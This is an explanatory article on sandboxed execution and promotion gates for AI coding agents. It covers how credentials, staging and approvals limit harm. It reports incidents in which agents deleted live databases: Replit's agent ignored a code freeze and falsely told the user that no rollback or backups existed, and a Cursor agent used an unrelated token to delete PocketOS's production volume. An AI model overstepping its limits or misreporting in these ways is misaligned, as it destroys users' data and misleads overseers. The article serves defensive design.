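# Sandboxed execution by default and production promotion gates for AI agents

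## What do production, sandbox and promotion gate mean for an AI agent?

Sandboxed execution by default and production promotion gates are meant to protect live systems from mistakes by AI agents, the programs that write code, run commands and change databases on a person's behalf. Sandboxed execution by default means that an agent acts in a sandbox, a copy of the system whose loss harms nobody, unless something outside the agent directs its actions elsewhere. A promotion gate keeps each route from the sandbox to production, the live system, closed until someone approves it separately. Both safeguards respond to cases in which agents with ordinary working access destroyed live data, as when an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a user's live database in 2025. "Non-production by default" is the name of a practice, not an established standard, and products differ considerably in how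 much of it they build in.

### How a tool call becomes an external effect

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) settled on this wording: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM (large language model) by itself only produces text, but that text can include requests to use a tool, such as running a shell command. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out each request and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. The loop continues until a stopping condition is met. A few months earlier, Willison had shared Solomon Hykes's blunter definition of an agent as an LLM "wrecking its environment in a loop". Willison's own definition leaves out "set by a user" because in some systems one model sets the goal for another.

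Suppose a company asks an agent to remove an unused column, `fax_number`, from its table of customers. The agent searches the company's code, finds nothing that reads the column, and writes one line of SQL, the standard language for databases: `ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN fax_number`. The database hasn't changed yet. Then the harness passes the line to a database client, which reads an address and a password from a settings file and connects. The database checks whether the account behind that password may alter tables. The account has permission, so the database deletes the column and every fax number in it.

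That is an external effect, an action that changes something outside the agents' own workspace. The database checked only the account's permissions, so it made no difference whether a person or a model had written the line. The text caused damage because the client presented a credential, meaning a password, key or token.

Agents often start with a lot of credentials. Wiesen, an engineer, notes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs with a real user's permissions by default and, without further limits, can do whatever that user can do. On a developer's laptop, those permissions may well include access to a saved key for the live database.

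Credential scope is the set of systems and operations that a key or token gives access to. Blast radius is everything that one faulty action can damage. If an agent's key only allows changes to the customer table, the blast radius of a bad command is that table and whatever depends on it. With a cloud administrator's key, the same agent could delete the whole database and possibly the backups.

### Development, staging and production

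Production means the live systems and data that real users or physical processes depend on. A non-production environment is a development, test or staging copy whose loss harms no user. Programmers try things out in development. Teams rehearse releases in staging, which they make as much like production as they can. *The Deployment Pipeline* (Farley, 2007) says a typical release moves from development machines through quality-assurance, performance-test and production staging environments to production. Martin Fowler's *Continuous Delivery* likewise describes moving software through "increasingly production-like environments".

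The SQL line that removes the column is identical in each of these environments, and only the address and credential differ. Farley's teams had a similar rule for their programs. They kept configuration out of compiled builds so that the same binary could run in any environment. The rule is sensible but awkward for agents, because a setting then decides whether a command runs as a harmless test or causes permanent loss. The default target is the environment in which an agent's action runs when nobody has chosen one. In a careless set-up, it is whatever that setting last held.

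A staging run shows what the command does to a table, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody needs the column. If the finance department's quarterly report reads fax numbers directly from production, and the report's code is in a spreadsheet outside the company's repository, the agent's search will miss the report and the staging test will pass.

Rollback, returning a system to an earlier recorded state, is also far easier outside production. Farley's teams kept a script for the database's starting structure and a dump of data to fill it, and before each deployment they reset the infrastructure as close to its base state as they could. They could also return to an older build of the program, rebuilding it from the stored source code if they had deleted the binary. These methods don't recover the data from a column dropped in production, such as `fax_number`. The older program will start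 and try to read the column, but the data will be missing until somebody restores it from a backup.

### A sandbox is not a staging copy

Wiesen defines a sandbox as "a constrained execution environment". The operating system launches a command with reduced permissions, and every process that the command starts inherits the same limits. For an agent, the important limits are on which files, networks and credentials it can reach. A sandbox restricts the process that acts, whereas staging is a system that the process acts on, so a team can easily have one without the other.

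Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a built-in sandbox that is off until the user turns it on. Once on, it lets shell commands write only to the project directory, a temporary directory and any folders the user has added. By default, a sandboxed command can still read almost the entire computer, including credential files, unless the user blocks them. The list of network hosts it may contact starts empty, so a sandboxed process can hold a production key but do no harm with it, because it can't send the key anywhere. If someone then allows the web address through which a cloud provider manages its customers' databases, the agent can use the key to delete a column or a whole database without breaking the sandbox's rules.

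Most database drivers ignore the proxy that carries the sandbox's traffic, so a direct database connection fails even when the host is on the allowlist. But the sandbox covers only shell commands. Local servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to outside tools, run outside it with the user's full access. An agent that cannot reach the customer table from the shell might therefore reach it through a database connector that runs as one of these servers.

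Masking a production key makes it hard to steal, but an agent can still do the same damage with it. When Claude Code masks a credential, the sandboxed command sees a placeholder, and the proxy swaps in the real value on requests to approved hosts, so those requests still authenticate. Narrowing the credential's scope gives more protection. In its cloud sessions, Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub token outside the agent's virtual machine and issues scoped credentials for repository access inside it. For containers that customers run themselves, Anthropic's advice includes reviewing which credentials and tokens are reachable from inside.

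The opposite combination is probably just as common. An engineer points an agent at the staging database and runs it on a laptop without a sandbox. If the agent wrecks staging, the engineer rebuilds it and loses an afternoon. But the agent is restricted to staging only by instruction, and nothing prevents it from opening the file with the production password and connecting to the production database instead.

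### Where the promotion gate comes from

The rule that programmers stay out of production long predates AI agents. In *Foundations of Computer Security*, a lecture course at the University of Texas at Austin, Young recounts the needs Steve Lipner of Microsoft described for commercial data processing. Programmers should develop and test on a nonproduction system, possibly with contrived data. Moving an application into production should take a special process that the company controls and audits, and managers and auditors should be able to see the system's state and logs.

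Lipner turned these requirements into labels by combining two older security models, Bell–LaPadula for confidentiality and Biba for integrity. The labels contain sets of categories, along with ranked levels that are omitted here. A person may read a file only if their confidentiality categories include all of the file's, and may change it only if their integrity categories include all of the file's. An application developer's only category is "development" for both confidentiality and integrity, while production data has the category "production" for both, so the developer can neither read nor change production data.

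Finished programs still have to reach production, which means changing their labels, and neither older model had an obvious way to do that. Lipner added a permission called "downgrade" and gave it to system controllers but not to developers. This is called separation of duties, and it means that whoever writes a change can't put it live. An agent that writes a migration (a script that alters a database's structure) and also has the credentials to run it on live data holds both roles.

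Farley approached the problem as one of quality. In his experience, releases involved people adjusting configuration files by hand, and someone always forgot something. In his deployment pipeline, every change a developer commits becomes a release candidate, which passes through "a series of gates". At the first gate, the system compiles the code and runs quick tests. At the second, it runs end-to-end functional tests in a dedicated environment, usually with stand-ins for external systems. Passing a gate automatically promotes the candidate to the next stage. After the second gate, the automation usually stops, and a person selects which candidate goes to user testing, performance testing or production.

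Farley and Jez Humble developed the idea at length in their book *Continuous Delivery* (2010), which also covers data migration and governance. The pipeline chapter, available online as InformIT's *Continuous Delivery* excerpt, describes a system in which operations staff deploy to staging and production at the push of a button, and developers can see which builds have been through which stages.

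Farley's gates test whether a build works but put few limits on who installs it. On one project, each server had a simple web page where a user could pick a candidate. Lipner's permission controls who may move a program and is no evidence that the program works. Agents need both kinds of check. Farley also accepted that a failed candidate was "effectively un-deployable without significant manual effort". That effort is a real obstacle for a busy developer, but perhaps a slight one for an agent that can quickly try a hundred workarounds.

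For agents, promotion means moving a change, an agent version or an access right from non-production to production. The promotion configuration is the approved record, kept outside the agent's control, of what may reach production, where, and until when. The promotion gate enforces that record by blocking any promotion not covered by a valid configuration. Teams write and approve the configuration in a separate procedure.

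### A change, an agent version and an access right

In the fax number example, the change is the migration script. After the agent runs it on staging, a reviewer approves it to run once on the production customer database. The approval covers only that version of the script and that database, so if the agent later edits the script to drop `phone_number` as well, the new version is unapproved.

*AgentCore harness versioning and endpoints*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes one way to version an agent. Each version is immutable and holds the model, system prompt, tools, memory, limits and environment. Callers reach a version through a named endpoint. If a team creates a PROD endpoint at version 2 and then changes the agent's tools, the change creates version 3, but PROD stays on version 2 until someone explicitly updates it. The endpoint called DEFAULT moves to version 3 immediately,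 so a company whose customers reach the agent through DEFAULT has no gate on agent versions. Amazon's older service for building agents is more cautious by default. According to AWS's *Deploy an agent*, edits go to a working draft with a test alias, and deployment requires another alias that points to a fixed version.

Approving version 3 for production means that the team trusts the agent's general behaviour enough to let real users depend on it. The team may have run a thousand test conversations first, but it can't learn from them whether the finance department still reads fax numbers. AWS offers rollback between versions of an agent, but this would bring back the old agent without restoring the missing column.

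The access right lets the agent's credential alter tables in production. It is the broadest of the three approvals because it covers every command within its scope, including ones nobody has thought of yet. It is often unnecessary, since a deployment pipeline can run the approved script with its own credential and the agent never needs a production key. Conversely, a team might grant an agent read access to production logs for an hour without approving any change.

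It is easy to grant one of these approvals while meaning to grant another. An AgentCore version includes tools and environment settings, so if a team stores a production key in those settings, promoting the version also promotes the access right. Permission prompts can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Sandbox* page for Codex describes sandboxing and approvals as "different controls that work together". The agent works on its own inside the sandbox boundary and goes through approval to act beyond it. What an approval covers depends on the product and the mode. When a sandboxed command in Claude Code asks to contact a new host, answering "Yes" allows access to that host for the rest of the session, and "Yes, and don't ask again" allows it in future sessions too. A user who only means to let the agent drop one database column may therefore give it continuing network access to the database. In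 Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier model reviews the request instead of the user, an approved list of hosts applies only to the command that needed it.

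## What has gone wrong when agents could reach production?

Between July 2025 and April 2026, agents doing routine work deleted live data belonging to three founders, who each described the incident publicly. None of the cases involved an attacker. In each, the agent sent an ordinary command with a valid credential, much as in the fax number example. Two other stories, about Amazon's cloud and a Swedish television series, are much less certain because the companies involved deny that AI was the cause.

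### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying out "vibe coding" on Replit. In vibe coding, a person describes an app in ordinary language and an agent programs it. At the time, Replit used the same database for preview, testing and production, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, so the agent's default target was the live database.

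Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze". Instructions in a file called `replit.md` also required the agent to get explicit permission before changing anything and to show each proposed change first. The agent nevertheless ran `npm run db:push`. A script with that name typically makes a database's tables match the structure described in the code, which can mean deleting tables. Fortune reported the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin said the data was real but the app was only a demo, and that he had lost about 100 hours of work to the episode.

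When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that no automatic backups existed. Both claims were false, and he restored the data from a backup. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots, including his complaint that the agent had earlier invented data and test reports. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the main point, writing that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this "should never be possible". Replit began to roll out separate development and production databases, improved its rollback tools and started work on staging environments. It also promised a planning-only mode in which a user can discuss changes but the agent cannot make them, which would enforce the kind of freeze Lemkin had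 only requested.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), is an unusually full account that includes his own mistakes. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses in data engineering. He was using Claude Code to move the website of another project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. He managed his cloud resources with Terraform, which creates, changes and deletes them to match a written description. Terraform records the real resources it manages in a state file, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes every resource listed there.

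Grigorev added the new site to his existing Terraform set-up for the live course platform, overruling Claude's recommendation to keep the two projects apart. A separate private network would have cost him perhaps $5 to $10 more a month.

On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev was working on a new computer, and the Terraform state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing platform and began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run partway through. He then asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those, which it began to do through AWS's command-line tool.

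Meanwhile Grigorev fetched the old Terraform folder, including the state file, and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. Grigorev did not notice the replacement. The agent then said it would use `terraform destroy` because that would be "cleaner and simpler". He found the reasoning logical and let the agent go ahead.

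The command deleted the database, the network, the server cluster and the load balancers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, and its automatic snapshots disappeared with it. Around midnight Grigorev paid for a faster level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS found a snapshot that he could not see in his console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. This account of the recovery comes from Grigorev, not Amazon, but he had little reason to play down the loss.

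`terraform destroy` would have done roughly what Grigorev wanted if the agent had kept the newer state file. With the old file in place, the command erased his business's main platform. A reviewer who saw only the command's text couldn't have known which would happen.

Grigorev has since set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and a nightly job that restores the latest one into a new database and runs a query on it. He moved the state file to shared storage and turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, though he notes that anyone can still disable the protection from the command line. He no longer lets the agent execute commands or write files. He reviews every plan and runs the commands himself, and he is considering separate AWS accounts for development and production at AI Shipping Labs.

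### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its data on Railway, a cloud platform. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion of that data to 24 April 2026 and identifies the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

According to the founder, Jer Crane, quoted in Financial Express, the agent was doing a routine task when it ran into a credential mismatch. It looked for an API token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the Railway storage volume that held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway asked for no confirmation. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he said Railway never warned him that the token could also delete volumes.

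Railway confirmed how the agent reached production. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to call `volumeDelete` on a production volume. The token had account scope, the broadest Railway offers, whereas a project token can be limited to one environment. Abdelwahab says that "the right scope existed" but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious, which supports much of Crane's complaint. Railway presumably saw only the request itself, so it probably can't confirm what the agent did beforehand.

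A customer who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. In another post, Abdelwahab shows simplified code for the delayed deletion, with the delay as its default, but the API call bypassed that delay. Railway staff knew of the difference. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's help forum, an employee explained it to a customer who had asked about a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident.

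Reports of what PocketOS lost conflict, mostly because they date from different times. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. In his post, saved on Readwise, he said the latest recoverable backup was three months old. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover data from the past few months. Railway later announced that it had recovered the database and that the customer had all its data again. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery, and Crane confirmed it, according to Financial Express. The later version is very probably right, since both sides agree on it. Rental companies still spent hours without recent bookings and customer records and had to reconstruct them by hand, according to Techzine.

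Crane blamed Railway for storing a volume's backups in the volume itself, and quoted documentation that said wiping a volume deletes all its backups. But Abdelwahab says the API call also deleted the backup entries, which made the backups look unavailable, though Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. Either way, PocketOS could not restore its recent data without help.

Railway now delays both API deletions and the deletion of backups by 48 hours, and it plans to make token scopes clearer. Abdelwahab also recommends a newer connection for agents, which uses short-lived tokens, limits access to chosen projects and offers a fixed set of tools. He claims this makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". That goes too far, because a fixed set of tools rules out some actions but still lets an agent use a permitted tool on the wrong target.

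### What an agent's confession is worth

The Replit and PocketOS agents both produced apologies, which the press quoted widely. The Replit agent wrote that it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed deleting a staging volume "would be scoped to staging only", then listed the principles it had violated.

An agent's explanation of why it deleted a database doesn't establish the cause. When a user asks for one, the model generates a plausible answer from the conversation so far, which by then includes the damage and usually an angry user. Such answers can be specific, confident and false, as the Replit agent's claims about backups were.

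The PocketOS explanation might be correct, since it fits the request that Railway received and a mix-up between staging and production is plausible, but several other explanations fit the request equally well. Abdelwahab writes that the agent decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated, but Railway could probably know that only from the agent's own output. Records made at the time are much better evidence. Railway's account establishes which token the agent used and what that token allowed, and neither fact depends on why the model acted as it did.

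### Two disputed cases

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that AWS had an outage in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool, make changes. Amazon has since called it a "user error". The dispute over AI's role resumed in March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's website and app. Internal documents seen by CNBC and the *Financial Times* listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that the reference to AI disappeared from the document before the meeting scheduled to discuss it. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI hadn't caused it. The company said its systems had allowed an engineering team's error "to have broader impact than it should have".

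The press and Amazon may disagree less than they seem to. If an engineer gives Kiro too much access and Kiro then runs a harmful command, both "AI outage" and "user error" are fair descriptions, and the remedy is much the same. When Amazon refers to broader impact, it is complaining about blast radius. Nolan does not report the command or the credential behind the December outage, so that account doesn't show which barrier was missing.

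The evidence for the television case is weaker still. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing anonymous sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* repeats the newspaper's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost. No one has publicly said what the agent was supposed to do.

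The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed the loss and moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027, but it disputes the cause. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that a TV4 spokesman first blamed a technical failure. The programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that the case did not involve an AI agent acting on its own and that the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. Finally, TV4 announced that its inquiry had attributed the loss to "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* reports that TV4's own news department had at first repeated the newspaper's version.

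This is not an established agent failure, because TV4 has explicitly ruled out AI and only anonymous sources contradict it. "The human factor" could still cover an employee who gave an agent too much access. Nobody disputes that the backup failed. The original footage survived, but editors must now cut the whole season again.

### Which barriers were missing

The three documented cases overlap, though not completely.

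| Barrier | Replit | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from production | None: one database for everything | None: the new site shared a Terraform set-up with the live platform | A staging environment existed, but the token also worked on production |
| Narrow credential scope | Development access included live data | Access covered the whole live platform | Account-wide token, created for managing domains |
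| Backups out of the command's reach | Yes, and Lemkin restored one | None that Grigorev could see; AWS found one | Only an old one, by Crane's account; Railway recovered the data |
| Confirmation before deletion | Requested in a text file | Command ran with automatic approval | None in the API |
| Enforcement of the user's instructions | None | None | None |

Written instructions failed in all three cases. Lemkin had called a freeze, Grigorev had asked the agent to delete only duplicates, and the PocketOS agent's output quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them. Instructions presumably prevent many mistakes too, but people don't publicize commands that an agent didn't run, so these cases are little evidence of how often instructions fail.

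A separate database would have protected Lemkin's data if the agent had no credential for the live one. A staging environment alone did not protect PocketOS, because the agent left it as soon as it found a token that worked elsewhere.

A confirmation prompt might have helped at PocketOS, where no person knew about the deletion until it was over. But Grigorev saw the agent announce `terraform destroy` and raised no objection, so he would probably have approved a prompt that read only "Run this command?" A prompt that listed the live database among the things to delete would have had a much better chance of preventing the deletion.

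A credential without permission to delete live data would have stopped all three final commands. This restriction works whether the agent has misread the task or ignored its instructions. It would have caused Lemkin and Crane little inconvenience, because neither building a demo nor fixing a staging problem requires permission to delete a production database. Grigorev's agent did need permission to create and delete AWS resources, so he would first have had to put the new site in its own account, or at least write permissions that excluded the course platform.

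All three founders got their data back, but Grigorev and Crane both depended on a copy that only the provider could reach. Grigorev writes that while he waited, he had to consider that the data might be permanently lost. Neither he nor Crane had arranged for that copy, so these recoveries may not be typical.

### How the Agent Incident Registry collects and codes cases

Five stories are weak evidence for general claims, but several organisations keep larger collections. The closest to this subject is *The Agent Incident Registry*, in which Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They found 602 candidates in 17 kinds of source, such as incident databases, security advisories, vendors' disclosures and court records, and then merged 115 duplicates. Each record needed a working link and a supporting word-for-word quotation.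 Thirty records rely on second-hand reports.

One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person who could see those labels checked every record. The paper therefore gives no figure for how often two people would independently agree. It also discloses that its authors work for a company that sells security products for agents.

The labels separate harm that happened from harm shown to be possible. Real harm occurred in 184 of the 487 records, or 38%, but that percentage mostly reflects the mix of sources. Of the 285 records from vendor-related disclosures and research demonstrations, only five involve real harm. Another 92 records are "safety failures", meaning no attacker triggered the event, and 87 of these caused real harm. The registry includes the Replit deletion, and the agent is classed as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without separate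 approval during a task Lemkin had delegated.

Only some of the 92 records are comparable to the Replit case. In ten, the system itself didn't take the harmful action, and many others involve physical machines that use no generative model. In 38 safety failures, a generative system acted, and 34 of those caused real harm. These 38 are the registry's closest count of cases like the three above, though any of them may have happened outside production. The field for tool access is "unknown" in all 487 records, so the registry cannot show how many agents had production credentials. 390 records also lack information on whether a safeguard worked.

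Among generative systems that acted, 8% of the records for agents that needed approval involved real harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous ones. This is weak evidence for approval gates because the approval group has only 25 records, and 23 of them are disclosures or research demonstrations, none of which harmed anyone. The other two both involved real harm. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares across the full catalogue as if every group had the same mix of sources, they got 41% for agents that needed approval and 45% for fully autonomous ones. They warn that the groups are too small for even this comparison to be conclusive.

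The records are more useful for finding gaps in tests. InjecAgent's 1,054 security tests for agents all hide an attacker's instruction in a tool's output, so an agent could pass all of them and still run `terraform destroy` with the wrong state file.

### Why incident collections cannot give a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of harmful runs divided by the number of all comparable runs. Incident collections include only some of the harmful runs and don't count the total. The registry is equally consistent with agents having made a million production runs in that period or a billion. Assuming, generously, that all 34 of its harmful cases took place on production, the known failures would come to about one in 29,000 if there were a million runs, and about one in 29 million if there were a billion.

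The count of 34 is also incomplete and hard to correct. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane chose to publish, but a large company with lawyers and a communications department might well not. Near misses are even less visible, because most firms have no reason to publicise them. Nolan quotes David Loker of CodeRabbit, a code-review company, on AI-written code that looked valid but would have taken down the company's production database if released. If the number of reported deletions doubled next year, agents might have become more error-prone, or twice as many might be in use.

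Collections also contain mistakes about individual cases. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) reports, in an AI-generated summary, that Grigorev "lost 2.5 years of data", but he recovered all of it about a day later. Counting that entry as a permanent loss would therefore be an error.

Cloud providers are in a better position to count uneventful runs, since every agent's request passes through their systems. But unless clients identify themselves, a provider can't reliably tell how many deletions came from agents. Railway's API, for example, treated the PocketOS request just as it would have treated one from an automated deployment script.

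## Why should an agent start outside production, and how is it kept there?

The default target matters when somebody forgets to choose one. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to drop the `fax_number` column and doesn't say from which database. If the default is staging, the agent drops the column there. The next morning, the engineer finds that the live table still has it and asks for the change to be promoted to production, having lost a few hours. If the default is production, the agent deletes every customer's fax number before anyone has reviewed the change, and the data may be lost permanently. The main argument for starting agents outside production is that such a mistake then causes only a delay.

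Delay can do harm, though. If a company tells an agent to revoke a leaked key and the agent revokes a test key instead, it may report success while a thief keeps using the leaked one. To catch this, the harness can print the name of the environment next to every result.

### When the default pays for itself

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often agents would do damage and how much work promotions take. A closed default, one that keeps agents out of production until someone lets them in, pays for itself when

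p·L·r > f·c

Here p is the chance that a task includes a damaging action on production if nothing prevents it, L is the average loss from such an action, and r is the share of that loss that the default prevents. The share of tasks that need a promotion is f, and c is the extra work one promotion takes. The left side is the loss avoided on an average task, and the right side is the extra work.

These numbers are illustrative, not measured. Suppose a damaging action causes a loss of 200 hours of work, and the sandbox default prevents half of that loss. If one task in ten needs a promotion and each promotion takes 10 minutes, promotions add an average of one minute per task. The default saves 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes, for each damaging action that would otherwise have happened, so it breaks even at one such action per 6,000 tasks (p = 1/6,000).

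| Change to the illustrative numbers | Break-even p |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 6,000 |
| Loss of 24 hours instead of 200 | 1 in 720 |
| Half of all tasks need promotion | 1 in 1,200 |
| A promotion takes an hour | 1 in 1,000 |
| The default prevents 90% of the loss | 1 in 10,800 |

Nobody has a good measurement of p, and incident collections can't supply one because they don't count uneventful runs. But a team may be able to judge whether it is above the threshold if the threshold is expressed as a yearly count. At 50 agent tasks per working day, a team runs about 12,500 a year, so a threshold of 1 in 6,000 is roughly two damaging actions a year. If the team would expect more than two without any barrier, it should block production access by default. For a team whose agents only correct typos on a brochure website, p and L are probably too low to justify the barrier.

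The least obvious term is r. A properly enforced closed default would have blocked the Replit and PocketOS deletions outright. Grigorev's request would have gone to promotion, where preventing the damage would have depended on a reviewer noticing the wrong state file. The more of an agent's work has to happen in production, the more r depends on the reviewer.

The condition leaves out the time needed to build and maintain a second environment. If that takes 40 hours a year, it adds about 12 seconds to each of 12,500 tasks and hardly changes the result. With only 500 tasks, it adds nearly five minutes to each, and the break-even p rises to about 1 in 1,000. A hobbyist therefore has a weaker case for a second environment than a company does, unless the hosting platform supplies one.

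An average also counts one 200-hour loss the same as 12,000 one-minute delays. A small firm that couldn't survive losing its customer data should probably accept a worse average to remove that risk. But c can be far more than 10 minutes of somebody's time if customers can't use the service while a repair waits for promotion.

### What keeps the agent out

A default gives little protection if it is only an instruction in the prompt, as Lemkin's freeze was. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agent safety and finds many projects moving towards explicit boundaries that the system's structure enforces. This is a literature survey, not an experiment, but it fits the incidents. A team can build such a boundary from several layers that catch different mistakes.

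The program that launches the agent should choose the agent's target environment. At Replit, apps find their database through a variable called `DATABASE_URL`. It holds the development address in the agent's sessions and the production address in the published app, so the agent can write code that works in both places without selecting a database. If the variable is missing, the launcher should stop or fall back to development.

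OpenAI applies a similar rule to its own use of Codex. A managed file called `requirements.toml` permits only the read-only and workspace-write sandbox modes, which rules out full access. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, argue more generally that the conditions for accepting an agent's work must stay outside the agent's control. In their example, an agent adds a check on bank account numbers to a payment system, but write restrictions keep it from altering the tests used to judge whether the check works.

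Choosing the target this way protects mainly against accidents. An agent with a shell can usually set `DATABASE_URL` to a different address for a single command, and if it has the production password, the command will succeed.

**Accounts and credentials.** Separate cloud accounts and credential stores close that gap. The staging account has no rights in production and can't open the store that holds the production password. A key that works in both places defeats this separation. So does a production key in a forgotten file on the developer's laptop, which is roughly what happened at PocketOS.

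Network rules allow only the application's servers and the deployment pipeline to connect to the live database, so an agent running anywhere else can't connect even if it finds a production key. The cloud provider's management address needs the same restriction.

An isolated runtime limits what the agent's processes can touch on the machine. Anthropic argues that it must isolate both files and the network. An agent under an attacker's influence could send out private keys if its network access were unrestricted, and could escape the sandbox and regain network access if its file access were. Running the whole session in a container or virtual machine also covers the built-in tools that Anthropic says Claude Code's own sandbox leaves out.

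The agent also needs data to work on. An empty database is safe, but an agent that can't finish its task there may look for another way, as the PocketOS agent did when it met a credential mismatch. A full copy of production is more useful, and deleting it would harm nobody, but it contains real customers' details, and a leak could harm all of those customers. Teams can mask the personal fields or generate artificial records, much like the contrived data in Lipner's requirements.

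A small team with time for only one of these layers should probably separate the credentials, because separate credentials still protect production when someone misconfigures the target.

### Why a production flag is a weak barrier

Many command-line tools use staging unless the user adds a word such as `--production`. The two commands might look like this:

`migrate drop_fax_number`

`migrate drop_fax_number --production`

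The flag helps a person who forgets to choose an environment, because the command is harmless without it. But an agent can type the flag as easily as the rest of the command. It may add the flag because the project's instructions show it in an example, or because the user asked for the column to be removed and the staging run left it in the live table. If the tool can read the production password from the same machine, the tool then connects and deletes the column.

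The `--production` flag becomes a real barrier when the program behind it has no production key. The flag then sends a request to a separate deployment service, which holds the key and checks whether a valid promotion configuration covers the script. Repeating the flag only sends more requests. A team can test its own set-up by removing the flag check from the tool and running the command in a rehearsal. If the command succeeds, the flag check was the only barrier.

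Settings work differently when a person chooses them before the agent starts. OpenAI uses the term "full access" for Codex's `danger-full-access` sandbox mode combined with an approval policy of `never`. An agent already inside a Codex sandbox can't escape by launching a second copy of Codex with those settings, because the new process inherits the sandbox's limits.

### Open, partial, closed and tiered defaults

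Products differ in what they allow before anybody configures them. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products, along with 59 papers and 26 security plugins, as of April 2026. They sort the defaults into four groups:

- An open default allows every action until the user restricts something. Their example is Aider, a coding tool with no sandbox.
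- A partial default lets common actions through and holds back dangerous ones. They put Claude Code and Cursor here.
- A closed default denies actions until someone configures permission. They put Codex and Google's Gemini CLI here.
- A tiered default varies by layer. The agent framework OpenClaw denies actions at the agent layer but allows tools inside its sandbox.

Wang and colleagues consider the closed default the safest and the most work to configure. They also argue that it becomes more open over time, because most products make it easy to add permissions during a session and hard to remove them. They don't measure how often this happens, but it is plausible, since an engineer who opens the network to install one package has little reason to remember to close it. This is a good reason to include an end date in a promotion configuration.

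These labels conflate whether an agent must ask before acting with what its commands can reach, as the current documentation for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI shows.

| Product | Review before an action | Reach of a command by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A classifier model on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans | Sandbox off until a user or administrator turns it on |
| Codex | An approval policy decides when it must ask | Sandbox usually limited to the workspace, network off |
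| Gemini CLI | Depends on the approval mode and on whether the user trusts the folder | Sandbox optional and reportedly off |

Claude Code's default has changed the most. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes an earlier read-only default, under which Claude Code asked before changing anything or running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that by August 2026 the default on the four plans in the table was auto mode, in which the classifier does most of the reviewing. With the sandbox off, a shell command that the classifier approves has the same access as the user.

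According to Anthropic's documentation as of May 2026, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed if its sandbox is turned on but can't start, for instance because a Linux package is missing. The `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` setting makes it stop instead. A team that relies on the sandbox to protect production needs this setting on an unattended server, where nobody is likely to see the warning.

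Codex has the most restrictive default of the three. OpenAI describes a sandbox that the operating system enforces, with network access turned off, plus an approval policy. These limits remove much of the access Codex would otherwise inherit from the user's account.

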